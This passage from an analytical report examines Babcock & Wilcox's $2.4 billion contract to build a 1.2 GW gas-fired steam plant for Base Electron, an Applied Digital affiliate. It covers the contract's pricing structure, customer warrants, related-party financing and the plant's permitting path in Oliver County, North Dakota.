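A delay may only postpone this rent by a year, so the fair comparison uses present values, which count later money as worth less. At a 10% discount rate, receiving 15 years of rent one year late would cost about $1 billion. Thirty years of extra gas, at $99 million a year, has a present value of a little over $900 million. If all the rent were profit, getting power one year sooner would roughly cover the cost of the lower efficiency over the life of the plant.

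Much of the rent has to cover building and running the data centers. If only half the rent were a gain, the break-even point would be about two years. For a finished building that stands empty for lack of power, it would be closer to one year, because the owner has already paid for construction.

On these assumptions, saving the three to five years that Young described would easily justify the extra gas, but saving less than a year would not, unless the steam plant was also cheaper to build. Steam looked like a good bet in November 2025, when Applied Digital was choosing between a promised start in 2028 and an uncertain wait for gas turbines. With a start in the second half of 2030, steam looks like a much weaker choice.

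The calculation also assumes that the data centers have no other source of power. Montana-Dakota Utilities supplies power to the buildings already open at Ellendale, so starting B&W's plant earlier would bring in no extra rent from them.

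## March 2026: the $2.4 billion contract is released

B&W and Base Electron signed the design-build agreement on February 26, 2026. Babcock & Wilcox (2026) announced the agreement and the full notice to proceed on March 4, and B&W's shares rose nearly 23% before the market opened, according to Reuters.

The agreement makes B&W responsible for engineering and building the plant and buying the equipment. Engineering and manufacturing had already begun under the limited notice. The March announcement did not mention the parts and services contract that B&W had expected in November, so the $2.4 billion appears to cover the finished plant but not its upkeep.

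B&W announced that the plant would supply Applied Digital's campuses. The same day, it told regulators in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the plant would "offset all power being used" at one Applied Digital data center. Offsetting means feeding as much electricity into the grid as the data center takes out. Later that month, Kenneth Young told investors that the plant would connect directly to the grid.

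### Siemens Energy and the other suppliers

Siemens Energy is B&W's subcontractor for the four turbine sets, which B&W will install. In March, B&W replaced its limited notice with clearance for the whole order.

B&W did not announce what it is paying for the turbines. That cost affects B&W's profit because Base Electron pays a fixed price for the boilers and turbines together. If Siemens Energy or a boiler factory charges more than B&W allowed for, B&W may have to absorb the difference.

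The 20 smaller sets that Babcock & Wilcox (2026) reserved from Siemens Energy in August are a separate order for other data center projects.

On the March call, Young said B&W was drawing on steelmaking and fabrication in the United States, its own factories, and partners in Central and Southeast Asia to make the boiler parts.

ABB, a Swiss maker of electrical equipment, has a smaller connection to the project than some coverage implied. EnergyTech's *Babcock & Wilcox Leads $2.4 Billion Power Plant Project* (2026) listed it with B&W, Siemens and Base Electron as a company that Applied Digital had hired to secure electricity. But both that article and Power Magazine's *Babcock & Wilcox Will Deliver 1.2 GW of Gas-Fired Capacity* described ABB's contract as one for medium-voltage equipment at Polaris Forge 2, the campus near Harwood. This equipment distributes electricity around a campus, and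 B&W did not name ABB as a supplier to the power station.

### What changed after November

The equipment stayed the same between the two announcements, while most of the commercial terms changed.

| | November 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Applied Digital | Base Electron, with a guarantee from Applied Digital |
| Authorization | Limited notice to proceed | Full notice to proceed |
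| Units | Four of 300 MW | Four of 300 MW |
| Stated output | 1 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Price | Over $1.5 billion | Up to $2.4 billion |
| Pricing basis | Not settled | About 18% fixed, the rest cost-plus |
| Turbine supplier | Not chosen | Siemens Energy |
| Start of operation | 2028 | No date in the announcement |

Young told investors that Applied Digital had guaranteed "full and timely performance" of all of the new customer Base Electron's obligations under the contract. B&W had good reason to want the guarantee, since Base Electron was a new company with no power stations.

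The price rose by about $900 million, or 60%. The increase per kilowatt appears to be only a third, from $1,500 to $2,000, because the stated output of the same four units also rose. At the higher output, the November price was $1,250 per kilowatt.

On the March call, Aaron Spychalla of Craig-Hallum asked about the increase. Young replied that the scope and final amount of a large project always vary until the customer gives full notice. The companies had since settled the scope, terms and split between fixed-price and cost-plus work, and he called the result a "normal evolution". He also put the November value at $1.4 billion, although Babcock & Wilcox had announced more than $1.5 billion at the time.

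Young attributed the increase to scope and terms but did not name any item that B&W had added or repriced. A larger scope is plausible, because he had warned in November that the plant would need other elements. The first estimate of $1,250 per kilowatt was also less than half the cost of Basin Electric's Bison plant, which suggests that the estimate left a lot out.

The change from a fixed price to cost-plus should lower the price, other things being equal, because a fixed-price contractor normally charges extra for the risk of overruns. But it could raise the announced figure if the $2.4 billion includes an allowance for problems that may never occur. The companies have not said how much of the $900 million increase comes from new work, higher prices or any such allowance.

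### Who pays if costs rise

The agreement splits the price into a fixed fee of $434,806,756, variable charges based on the work performed, and certain other amounts. In its quarterly report in May, Babcock & Wilcox put the variable charges at $2.0 billion and defined them as reimbursable costs plus a mark-up.

Babcock & Wilcox (2026) explained on the March call that the $435 million "fixed fee" is the price of the boilers and steam turbines, so B&W has to pay for making or buying them out of it. The name is slightly misleading because in many cost-plus contracts, the fee is the contractor's profit. A profit of $435 million would be 18% of the contract.

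This division applies the fixed price to the part of the job B&W knows best. The less predictable work, including nearly all the construction, is cost-plus. B&W still bears some risk on the equipment, for example if steel prices or tariffs rise. However, the agreement allows adjustments to the fixed fee under certain conditions, which B&W did not summarize.

B&W has not given the mark-up in its summaries of the agreement. If it were 10%, the $2.0 billion would consist of about $1.82 billion in costs and $180 million for B&W's overheads and profit. If costs then ran 10% over, someone would have to pay another $182 million.

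Who would pay for the overrun depends on whether the total in B&W's March filing, "up to" $2.4 billion, is a binding maximum or an estimate. If it is a maximum, B&W would have to absorb the overrun, which would be about twice its 2026 adjusted EBITDA target. If it is an estimate, Base Electron would pay, and B&W would earn an extra $18 million if its mark-up is a percentage of the cost. In May, B&W gave the total as $2.4 billion, without "up to". Young's description of the work as cost-plus suggests that the figure is an estimate, but he did not say what happens above $2.4 billion, and the summaries in the two filings don't cover it.

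B&W also gave its customer warrants, which served as a kind of discount. Applied Digital had received a warrant for 2.6 million B&W shares with the limited notice. When Base Electron signed the full agreement, a second warrant for up to 7.86 million shares took effect. Both allow the holder to buy shares at $4.11 each. Later in March, Applied Digital transferred half of these rights to Base Electron.

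B&W valued the warrants at about $72.5 million when it granted them, or about 3% of the contract price, and is deducting that sum from its revenue over the life of the agreement. The warrants also give the customer a reason to want B&W to do well, since they are worth more when B&W's shares rise.

### Payment, delay and cancellation

B&W filed the agreement with its May report and, according to the exhibit list, redacted confidential passages. In its summaries, B&W names the main protections for each side but gives no payment dates, penalty rates or cancellation charges.

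Spychalla also asked about the timing of payments. Young answered his questions about the price and the schedule but did not say when Base Electron would pay.

B&W's first-quarter accounts do not show a surge of money from customers. Advance billings, the amounts B&W has billed for work it has yet to do, fell from $112.0 million to $106.5 million. The amount it owed suppliers rose by $39.6 million, which helped keep its cash flow positive. These totals cover the whole company, so changes on other projects could have offset a payment from Base Electron.

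The agreement provides for liquidated damages if B&W is late. These are sums the two sides fix in advance, usually for each day of delay, so that the customer does not have to prove its losses in court. Contracts normally cap these damages. A cap of 10% of the price, for example, would be $240 million. That would be a severe loss for B&W but would replace only about two months of rent from the data centers that 1.2 GW could support.

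B&W may not owe anything for the plant's delay from 2028 to 2030. Construction contracts usually give the contractor more time when the customer causes the delay, and Base Electron was still working on permits in November 2026. B&W might even be able to claim the cost of waiting.

The contract also includes performance guarantees. In power station contracts, these typically cover output, heat rate and emissions, and the contractor has to fix any shortfall or pay for it. A guaranteed heat rate would be valuable to Base Electron because a heat rate 1% worse than promised would add nearly $3 million a year to the fuel bill, based on the earlier illustrative figures with gas at $3 per million Btu.

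The agreement also has what B&W calls standard provisions for ending or suspending the work. Such provisions often let a customer cancel for its own reasons if it pays for completed work and for the supplier contracts that the builder has to break. The full notice therefore commits Base Electron to a $2.4 billion project, but the company would probably not have to pay the full amount if it canceled. B&W warns investors that customers may cancel or change contracts in its backlog.

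### The missing completion date

In its March announcement, B&W no longer gave the 2028 date that Barchart had reported in January and promised only a suitable schedule. On the call, Young said he was confident of finishing on time, although he was waiting for specific start dates for on-site construction.

In its May report, B&W gave 2029 as the target for commercial operation, without noting that this was later than the previous target or explaining why. This first delay in the published schedule came within about ten weeks of the full notice, well before Base Electron gave late 2030 as the date.

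B&W's revenue forecast also suggested a later finish. At the end of March, its backlog was $2.73 billion, including about $360 million from other customers. It expected to recognize $604 million of the backlog as revenue in 2027 and $1.55 billion after that. Even if all the revenue from other customers came after 2027, about $1.2 billion of the Base Electron contract would too. With half the contract's value not yet recognized as revenue at the start of 2028, the plant was unlikely to be running that year.

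Little of the work was complete at this stage. B&W recorded $31.0 million of revenue from the contract in the first quarter, or 1.3% of its value.

### Cost per kilowatt

Of the contract's $2,000 per kilowatt, the boilers and turbines account for about $360 and everything else for about $1,640. Young said some other customers wanted B&W to supply only the boilers and turbines, with a different arrangement for construction. Such a contract could cost less than a fifth as much per kilowatt without being a better deal, so the split matters when comparing this contract with B&W's later orders.

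The table compares the contract with two gas plants in the Dakotas, using prices from Power Magazine's *New Gas-Fired Power Stations Planned for North and South Dakota*.

| Project | Type | Price | Capacity | Price per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B&W's contract | Boilers and steam turbines | Up to $2.4 billion | 1,200 MW | $2,000 |
| Bison, North Dakota | Combined-cycle | Nearly $4 billion | 1,490 MW | About $2,700 |
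| Toronto, South Dakota | Simple-cycle | $378 million | 145 MW | About $2,600 |

Comparisons of cost per kilowatt can be misleading. The Toronto plant costs almost as much per kilowatt as Bison, although simple-cycle plants like Toronto are normally much cheaper to build than combined-cycle plants like Bison. This is partly because the Toronto plant is small and probably also because the project includes a new 4.9-mile transmission line.

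The Bison and B&W figures may also cover different costs. Basin Electric will own Bison, and a utility often announces the full cost of bringing a plant into service. B&W's $2.4 billion is what one contractor will charge. Base Electron may have to pay separately for land, permits, a gas pipeline, the grid connection, and its own engineers and lawyers. It will also have to finance the plant for years before selling any electricity.

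Interest alone could be a large item. If Base Electron borrowed the whole price at 8% and spent it evenly over four years, its average debt during construction would be $1.2 billion:

$1.2 billion × 8% × 4 years = $384 million

That adds $320 per kilowatt. If the land, pipeline, grid connection and other owner's costs came to another 10% of the contract price, they would add $200. The total would then be about $2,520 per kilowatt, which would erase three quarters of the apparent saving over Bison. These costs depend heavily on the site, and a long pipeline or new transmission lines could cost far more than 10%.

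Power Magazine does not break down Bison's price, so the gap may be wider than this. If Basin Electric also left out interest and its connections, B&W's plant would still be nearly $700 per kilowatt cheaper.

The output figure is also uncertain. Power stations use some of their own electricity to run pumps and fans, and B&W has not said whether the 1.2 GW includes that electricity. If it does, and the plant uses 5% of its output, Base Electron would have 1,140 MW to sell and would be paying B&W about $2,100 per kilowatt.

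The plant is probably somewhat cheaper to build than a new combined-cycle plant nearby, but the evidence does not establish the saving of a quarter that the two headline prices imply. Most of B&W's price is an estimate of costs it has yet to incur, so the final figure could be higher.

### The option for another 1.2 gigawatts

B&W also announced in March that Base Electron was evaluating an option for another 1.2 GW. Wes Cummins said Applied Digital was considering the option with Base Electron to support future development. On the call, Young described it as an interest in buying the additional capacity, possibly for a different location.

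An option usually means a right to buy on agreed terms. B&W gave no price, deadline or delivery date for the option on a second plant, and left it out of its summary of the agreement for regulators. In the announcement's legal disclaimer, B&W called it a "potential option". In March, the second plant was therefore closer to a sales prospect than to an order, and the $2.4 billion does not include it.

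B&W was nevertheless preparing for more work. Young said it was trying to reserve capacity at Siemens Energy for another four turbines and was talking to other manufacturers.

Two such plants would produce up to 2.4 GW, more than Applied Digital's five leased campuses need, so the company would have to find new tenants to use it all.

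## Who owns Base Electron and who pays for the plant

Base Electron has to pay Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) for most of the plant before it has any electricity to sell. In August 2026, B&W moved its target for starting operation from 2029 to 2030. Until the plant is running, the money can come only from Base Electron's owners, lenders, or Applied Digital, which has guaranteed the contract.

### How independent Base Electron is

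An independent power producer (IPP) is independent of utilities but can still belong to its customer. Base Electron is legally separate from Applied Digital, but Applied Digital's executives and directors formed it, according to *Applied Digital's AI Pivot Turns Bitcoin Miner into $36bn Landlord*. Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) described Base Electron in its May report as "an IPP backed by Applied Digital". B&W dropped the phrase in August but did not report any change to the guarantee.

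The two companies also have an exclusive customer-provider relationship. This probably means that Base Electron can sell only to Applied Digital, or must offer it the power first. It cannot mean that Applied Digital buys all its power from Base Electron, since utilities supply its existing sites. The difference between selling only to Applied Digital and offering it the power first would matter a great deal if Applied Digital needed less than the plant's full output.

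Applied Digital classifies Base Electron as a related party, meaning the two companies share owners or decision-makers. Applied Digital warns investors in its annual report that several of its directors also sit on the boards of related companies such as Base Electron. It does not say in that warning how many sit on Base Electron's board, or who owns the roughly 90% that Applied Digital does not. B&W's summaries of the contract do not name the other owners either.

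Applied Digital's main safeguard is its audit committee, which must approve or ratify any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an officer or a large shareholder has an interest. The company also says that most of its directors are independent. Shareholders disputed that in two 2023 lawsuits over other matters. A Nevada court dismissed one in 2024, and as of July 2026 a federal court in Texas had not ruled on a motion to dismiss the other.

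### Why the plant is not in Applied Digital's accounts

Applied Digital reports changes in the value of its Base Electron stake as investment gains or losses. This means it does not add Base Electron's assets and debts to its own, as it would if it consolidated the company. So the plant, and any money Base Electron borrows to build it, should stay off Applied Digital's balance sheet.

American accounting rules can require a company to consolidate another even if it owns only a small part of it. Applied Digital must consolidate Base Electron if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect Base Electron's results and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. A guarantee of a $2.4 billion contract could easily produce a significant loss, so not consolidating Base Electron seems to depend on the view that somebody else directs it. Because the two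 companies share directors, that is a matter of judgment, and the conclusion could change if Applied Digital gained more control.

Consolidating Base Electron could greatly increase Applied Digital's reported debt. Applied Digital's subsidiaries issued about $6.1 billion of bonds between November 2025 and June 2026 to build data centers. If Base Electron borrowed $2 billion for the plant, consolidation would add about a third to that amount.

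### The money so far

Applied Digital recorded a $2.0 million gain on its Base Electron stake in the year to May 2026. The gain measures the change in the stake's value, not how much Applied Digital invested or how much capital Base Electron has raised.

Based on Babcock & Wilcox's accounts, Base Electron had paid at most about $60 million, or 2.5% of the contract price, by the end of June 2026. B&W had recorded $131.7 million of revenue from the contract by then. Base Electron owed it $73.9 million in unpaid bills and had paid or been billed for only $1.5 million of work in advance.

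The unpaid bills made up 43% of everything B&W's customers owed it. They were not necessarily late, since large customers often have a month or two to pay. Over the same six months, the amount B&W owed its suppliers rose by $100 million to $169.6 million. Those figures cover all of B&W's projects, but they suggest suppliers were also waiting for some of their money.

B&W does not name a lender to Base Electron in its quarterly reports. Applied Digital describes its own recent loans in detail, and none is specifically for the power station, though the company could use part of a $430 million general corporate credit line to fund it. Lenders to a new power station normally hold back most of the money until it has permits and a signed power supply agreement. Base Electron still lacked permits in November.

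### From the tenant's rent to B&W's suppliers

Once the plant is running, the money should pass through four sets of contracts.

| Who pays | Who receives it | What it is for | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center tenants | Applied Digital | Rent and some running costs | $99.8 million of base rent in the year to May |
| Applied Digital | Base Electron | Electricity, under power supply agreements | No electricity to buy until the plant starts |
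| Base Electron | B&W | Engineering, equipment and construction | $73.9 million owed at the end of June |
| B&W | Siemens Energy and other suppliers | Turbines, boiler parts and other work | $169.6 million owed to all suppliers |

The price of the electricity has to repay whoever funds the plant before it opens. That price is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the plant costs $3.0 billion in total, including interest, land and connections. To repay that sum over 30 years with a 10% return, Base Electron would need about $320 million a year. At 90% of full output, the cost per megawatt-hour would be:

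$34 for the plant + $30 for gas = $64

The plant's power would cost about $600 million a year, assuming gas at $3 per million Btu and excluding staff and maintenance. That is over 40% of the $1.4 billion a year that data centers using the plant's full output might earn in rent. Whether Applied Digital or its tenants pay for the power could therefore determine whether those data centers make a profit.

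The tenant appears to pay at the first campus, Ellendale. Applied Digital recovered $14.9 million from the tenant there in the year to May, equal to the expenses it listed as reimbursable. BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Digital Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* lists $8.1 million of "power pass-through and other revenue" for the quarter to February. The campuses that would use Base Electron's power do not have leases yet, and the terms may differ.

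### What Applied Digital's guarantee is worth

If Base Electron failed to pay, B&W could seek payment from Applied Digital. At the end of May 2026, Applied Digital had $1.6 billion of unrestricted cash, less than the roughly $2.3 billion of work left on the contract. But Applied Digital would not owe that sum all at once, since B&W would presumably stop work if the payments stopped. The amount at risk at any time is mainly the work B&W has done but not been paid for, plus the cost of canceling its supplier orders.

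B&W would also have to wait behind other creditors for much of Applied Digital's rent. Applied Digital borrows through separate subsidiaries that own the campuses, and their bondholders have first claim on the income. Macquarie, an Australian investment group, had put $1.8 billion into one of the holding companies above these subsidiaries, mostly as preferred equity, which is normally paid before ordinary shareholders. Only what remains can reach the parent company that guaranteed B&W's contract. The banks behind the $430 million credit line also have security over most of the parent's assets.

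The guarantee makes B&W much safer than Base Electron's promise alone would. It is also lopsided for Applied Digital, which owns about 10% of Base Electron but may have to pay all of its construction bills. The deal could still make sense if Applied Digital gets cheap power or some other payment in return, which would depend on terms the companies have not announced.

### If the plant is late

If the plant is delayed, Base Electron is the first to lose money. If it had borrowed the full contract price at 8%, each extra month before the plant opened would add $16 million of interest. B&W would share the loss only if it caused the delay.

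A delay to the plant is unlikely to affect Applied Digital's existing tenants, because all five leased campuses should open before the plant and need other sources of power anyway. It would mainly affect sites that Applied Digital has yet to lease. If the company signed leases for those sites that relied on the plant and then missed the opening dates, it could lose the tenants. It warns investors that customers may be able to terminate a lease if it does not finish a building on time.

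### If a campus has no tenant

Applied Digital's take-or-pay leases protect it only at campuses that already have tenants. If a quarter of the plant's output had no data center to use it, someone would still have to pay about $80 million a year of the plant's construction cost.

The power supply agreement determines who bears the loss if Applied Digital doesn't use all the plant's capacity. If Applied Digital has promised to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it, Applied Digital bears the loss. If it pays only for the electricity it takes, Base Electron would have to sell the rest on the wholesale market. The plant's connection to the public grid makes that physically possible, but exclusivity might prevent it. Even if Base Electron could sell there, it would be competing with plants that burn much less gas for the same output.

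A lender would probably insist on fixed payments for capacity, since Base Electron has only one intended customer. These payments would make the plant easier to finance by moving the risk to Applied Digital, which would be committed to paying for power for data centers it had not leased to tenants.

### If gas prices rise

Each $1 rise in the price of gas per million Btu would add about $95 million a year to the plant's fuel bill at 90% output. Power supply agreements often pass the cost of fuel to the buyer. Under some, called tolling agreements, the buyer supplies the gas and pays the plant's owner to turn it into electricity. If Applied Digital had a deal like this and passed its power costs to tenants, the tenants would bear the increase.

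Base Electron would bear a rise in gas prices if it had agreed to sell electricity at a fixed price, unless it had also fixed the price of its gas. Applied Digital would still be affected even if its tenants paid the increase, because expensive power makes a site harder to lease. In its annual report, the company says that higher power costs could put its data centers at a disadvantage against competitors with cheaper power.

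B&W has little direct exposure to the price of gas, but it would suffer if expensive gas persuaded its customer to cancel.

### The warrants B&W gave its customer

B&W issued two warrants covering 10.46 million shares in all. The larger one, for three quarters of the shares, depended on the customer going ahead with the whole project and vested only when Base Electron signed the contract in February. The smaller one, issued in November 2025, did not have this condition. In March, Applied Digital passed on warrants for half of the shares, 5.23 million, to Base Electron.

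The holders can exercise the warrants until about the end of 2032. If they exercised them all and paid the $4.11 a share in cash, B&W would receive $43 million and issue new shares equal to 7% of those outstanding in August.

B&W records the warrants as a liability and revalues them every quarter. The liability represents what B&W's other shareholders stand to give up, which grows as the share price rises because B&W would still be selling the shares for $4.11. B&W will probably never pay this sum in cash.

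The table gives B&W's valuations. The February figure is the June total minus the opening balance and B&W's $64.4 million revaluation expense.

| Date | November warrant | February warrant | Total | Value per share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $8.3 million | Not yet recorded | $8.3 million | $3.18 |
| February 26, 2026 | Not valued separately | $64.3 million | Not given | $8.18 |
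| March 31, 2026 | $35.5 million | $107.3 million | $142.8 million | $13.65 |
| June 30, 2026 | $34.0 million | $102.9 million | $136.9 million | $13.09 |

The liability grew by $128.7 million in six months. In the accounts, half of this came from recording the February warrant for the first time and half from revaluing both warrants afterward. But the rising share price explains more than half of the increase, because B&W's shares had already risen when it recorded the February warrant. If B&W had counted both warrants in December at $3.18 a share, the liability would have started at about $33 million and grown by $104 million, nearly all of it because of the higher share price.

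The warrant liability that B&W reported for the end of 2025 may have been too low. B&W also recorded an asset for the warrant, fixed at its value on the day of the grant, and at year-end the asset and the liability were both $8.268 million. That suggests the liability did not yet include any rise in the share price after the grant. If so, some of the expense that B&W recorded in early 2026 reflects share-price gains from late 2025.

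A warrant is worth more than the profit from using it immediately, because the holder can wait for the shares to rise further. B&W assumed that its share price would remain extremely volatile, at 110% a year, which makes waiting more valuable. With that assumption, the standard Black-Scholes option-pricing formula values a warrant at about $13 when the shares trade at $14, compared with about $10 from using it immediately.

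The revaluation produced a non-cash expense of $64.4 million in the first half of 2026, slightly more than B&W's net loss for the period.

Applied Digital recorded the other side of this as income, gaining $89.2 million on its B&W warrants in the year to May and $8.8 million on the B&W shares it had bought for $2 million. Together, these gains exceeded the $87.5 million operating profit of its two main businesses. The gain on the shares implies a B&W share price of about $21.60 at the end of May, compared with roughly $14 a month later. A fall of that size would have reduced the value of the B&W warrants and shares that Applied Digital still held by about $40 million.

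### The case for a separate power company

Applied Digital is already raising billions of dollars for data centers, and a separate company can bring in other investors to pay for the plant. Some investors would rather fund a power station, which can earn a steady income under a long contract, than a data center whose value depends on demand for AI. Applied Digital finances its campuses in a similar way, giving each group of lenders a claim on particular buildings rather than on the whole company.

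A dedicated supplier can also build for one customer's needs. A utility would have to consider its other customers and might need regulators' approval to charge those customers for part of the plant.

Whether this lowers the cost of borrowing depends on who promises to buy the power. In April, an Applied Digital executive told analysts that investment-grade borrowers generally pay less than three percentage points above the benchmark rate, while weaker ones pay 3.5 to 4.5, depending on the structure and the buyer, MarketBeat reported. Base Electron might get the lower rate if a hyperscaler guaranteed the electricity payments, but it would probably pay more with only Applied Digital's backing. Each percentage point on $2 billion of debt adds $20 million a year in interest.

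Applied Digital's guarantee weakens the argument for separation. If the plant runs into trouble during construction, its losses can reach Applied Digital anyway.

### The case against it

Applied Digital and Base Electron have opposite interests when they set the price of electricity. Every extra dollar per megawatt-hour would move about $9.5 million a year from Applied Digital, or its tenants, to Base Electron. Applied Digital's share of that gain, through its stake, would be worth less than $1 million, and the rest would go to Base Electron's other owners. If those owners include Applied Digital's executives or directors, they would gain from a price that hurts the company they run. The audit committee can reject a bad deal, but outside shareholders would need to see the price to judge whether the committee had done its job.

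The March transfer of warrants raises the same problem. At B&W's valuation two weeks later, the half that went to Base Electron was worth about $71 million. B&W described the transfer without giving a price. If Applied Digital received nothing in return, its shareholders kept only about a tenth of that half, through the company's stake in Base Electron. The transfer could also have been Applied Digital's payment for that stake, in which case it may have been a fair exchange.

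Another weakness is Base Electron's reliance on one customer. It was set up to serve Applied Digital, and if it lost that customer, it would have to find new buyers for the power from a very large plant.

### Is the financing circular?

In late November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The warning was about AI financing in general, not these companies.

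Financing is circular when a supplier helps fund its customer, so that some of the supplier's sales depend on its own money. B&W's warrants make its arrangement with Base Electron slightly circular. At the end of June, Base Electron owed B&W $73.9 million and held warrants on B&W's shares worth about $68 million. If Base Electron sold the warrants to pay the bill, B&W's shareholders would in effect be funding B&W's revenue.

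Applied Digital received equity from the builder of its power station, and it has made similar deals with its own customer. When CoreWeave signed leases at Ellendale in 2025, Applied Digital gave it warrants to buy 21.5 million Applied Digital shares at $7.19 and $10.75 each. CoreWeave had transferred all the warrants to trading firms by the end of October that year.

Even at their June value, B&W's warrants were worth less than 6% of the $2.4 billion contract, and B&W has not reported lending its customer any money beyond the usual unpaid bills. More than nine tenths of the price has to come from elsewhere, and the lack of information about its source is a bigger concern than the circularity.

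A fall in demand for AI data centers could also hurt all three companies at once. Applied Digital would struggle to lease new campuses, and its guarantee would be worth less. Base Electron could lose its only customer just as B&W's shares fell on fears for the contract. On B&W's assumptions, if its shares fell back to $4, the value of Base Electron's warrants would drop from $68 million to about $18 million, but Base Electron would still owe B&W the same amount.

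## 2026: the proposed plant in Oliver County, North Dakota

Base Electron wants to build the plant in Oliver County, a farming and coal-mining county northwest of Bismarck with about 1,900 residents. Tyler Hamman presented the project, called the Missouri Bend Energy Center, to the Minot business group on November 9, 2026. At 1,200 MW, it would be slightly bigger than the coal-fired Coal Creek Station near Underwood, the state's largest power station at just over 1,100 MW, Minot Daily News reported.

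Missouri Bend is almost certainly the plant in B&W's contract, although this is an inference from matching details. The customer, output, price and steam turbines are the same, and Hamman's schedule closely matches the one B&W gave investors in August. Base Electron incorporated only in December 2025, so it is unlikely to have two $2.4 billion steam plants under way.

### Location, gas and water

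Hamman said the plant would support a nearby Applied Digital data center. This appears to be Polaris Forge 3, near the county seat, Center. *Oliver County*, a petition residents started in February 2026, places Applied Digital's site between Center and Hannover. The power station's site is less certain, but its name suggests it would be near the Missouri River, which runs along the county's eastern edge.

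At full output the plant would need about 280 million cubic feet of gas a day, far more than a local distribution line can carry. One possible source is the Bakken East Pipeline, which will take gas from the oil fields of McKenzie County to eastern North Dakota. By early October, WBI Energy, a sister company of Montana-Dakota Utilities, had decided to build the pipeline, according to *Minnkota plans gas-fired power plant in Cass County, adding to energy development* (Carmenaty, 2026). It will have to cross the middle of the state, but it may not serve Missouri Bend or have room for the gas Missouri Bend needs.

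In 2025, Applied Digital wrote a letter of support for one of the new pipelines then under consideration. An executive told Government Technology that he hoped it would allow more gas-fired generation near Harwood, so that the company's campus there could expand. Minnkota Power Cooperative, which supplies Cass County Electric, intends to use gas from the Bakken East pipeline for a 400 MW plant near Mapleton that could open in 2031 or 2032.

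Missouri Bend would need a branch line even with a main pipeline nearby. For Bison, WBI Energy is to lay about 16 miles of 24-inch pipe and get separate permits for it.

The plant's need for water depends on whether Base Electron chooses cooling towers or air-cooled condensers. Applied Digital has assured residents that its new data centers use very little water because they circulate coolant in a closed loop, but those assurances do not cover a steam power station. Cooling towers might use 17 million gallons a day. The Missouri River could supply that, since it usually carries more than 10 billion gallons a day past Bismarck, but Base Electron would need a state water permit and probably a federal permit for an intake.

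### The approvals it needs

In November 2026, Base Electron was still near the start of the permitting process.

| Approval | Who decides | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | Oliver County | Base Electron was working on it on November 9, 2026 |
| Certificate of site compatibility | North Dakota Public Service Commission | Base Electron had yet to apply on November 9, 2026 |
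| Air permit to construct | North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality | Base Electron had yet to apply on November 9, 2026 |
| Water permit | North Dakota Department of Water Resources | Unclear |
| Grid connection | Grid operator and owner of the local lines | Unclear |

The site certificate is the state's main decision on where a power station may go. The commission asks whether the plant would do minimal harm to the environment and to residents' welfare. Some land is off limits, and in other places, called avoidance areas, the developer has to show that it has no reasonable alternative.

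The certificate for Bison, a recent example, took five months. Basin Electric applied on March 5, 2025. The North Dakota Public Service Commission declared the application complete on May 8, held a hearing on June 30 and issued the certificate on August 7 (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, 2025).

The air permit took twice as long. Basin Electric applied on February 10, 2025, but left out a required study of the plant's effect on areas with the strictest air protection, which include Theodore Roosevelt National Park. It supplied the study on June 6 and amended the application again on June 17, according to the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality. The department issued the permit on December 29, according to Basin Electric's *Bison Generation Station receives air permit*.

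If Base Electron filed both applications on December 1, 2026, and the state moved at the same pace, the certificate would arrive in early May 2027. The air permit would follow in mid-June if the application was complete when filed, or in October if it had gaps like Basin Electric's. Hamman's hope of breaking ground in spring therefore leaves almost no time for delays.

Base Electron might be able to start work that needs no air permit before it receives one. For Bison, the commission told Basin Electric to obtain the permits for each portion of the project before building that portion. But the commission also required Basin Electric to strip the topsoil before it froze in late fall, unless the commission agreed otherwise. If Base Electron faced the same condition, a permit delayed to the end of 2027 could push its work to the following spring.

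Basin Electric may also have had an easier site than Base Electron will have. Its 240 acres were already zoned for industrial use, and the project displaced no homes. By the hearing, Basin Electric had surveyed the land for wetlands, wildlife habitat and archaeological remains, and modeled the noise.

Bison's schedule allows about three and a half years from the certificate to the first unit's commercial operation, and another year for the second. At that pace, if Missouri Bend received its certificate in May 2027, it would produce its first power around the end of 2030 and reach full output in late 2031. Hamman's "second half of 2030" is plausible for one unit but looks optimistic for all four. The same order lists Bison's cost as $3.68 billion, including financing fees but not transmission connections. That is about $2,470 per kilowatt, which narrows the difference in cost per kilowatt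 between Bison and B&W's contract.

### Buying equipment before getting permits

B&W could order boilers and turbines in March because the siting law restricts work on the land, not purchases. The law's definition of construction, as reproduced in a 2025 bill from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly, includes "clearing of land, excavation, or other action affecting the environment of the site". This does not cover factory work such as welding boiler tubes, so the equipment could be on order in March even though the plant was still a proposal in November.

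The developer takes a financial risk instead of a legal one. If the county or the commission refused permission, Base Electron would own equipment it could not install there. It could probably use the boilers at another site, but much of the engineering for foundations, cooling and pipelines would be wasted.

That risk was still modest in the middle of the year, when B&W had recorded only about 5% of the contract as revenue, but it grows as the factories finish more equipment. The longer permitting is delayed, the more money Base Electron will have committed before it knows whether it can build the plant.

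### From the plant to the data center

Base Electron plans to sell electricity from Missouri Bend to the plant's main customer, Applied Digital, under a long-term power purchase agreement. The plant would be close to Applied Digital's campus, but a utility would deliver the electricity through the public grid, if Applied Digital's July description still holds.

Under a June 2026 agreement, Montana-Dakota Utilities would deliver up to 430 MW to Polaris Forge 3, and Applied Digital would be responsible for buying the energy. The North Dakota Public Service Commission must approve the agreement before Montana-Dakota can supply any power (Scott, 2026, *Montana-Dakota Utilities Signs Power Deal With Applied Digital*).

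In a wholesale market, such a purchase is usually a financial arrangement. Base Electron would receive the market price where the plant joins the grid, and Applied Digital would pay the market price where the campus draws power. One company would then pay the other whatever is needed to reach their agreed price.

Prices differ from place to place when transmission lines are congested, and the contract has to assign that cost. If power cost $5 more per megawatt-hour at the campus than at the plant, the difference on 430 MW around the clock would be:

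430 MW × 8,760 hours × $5 ≈ $19 million a year

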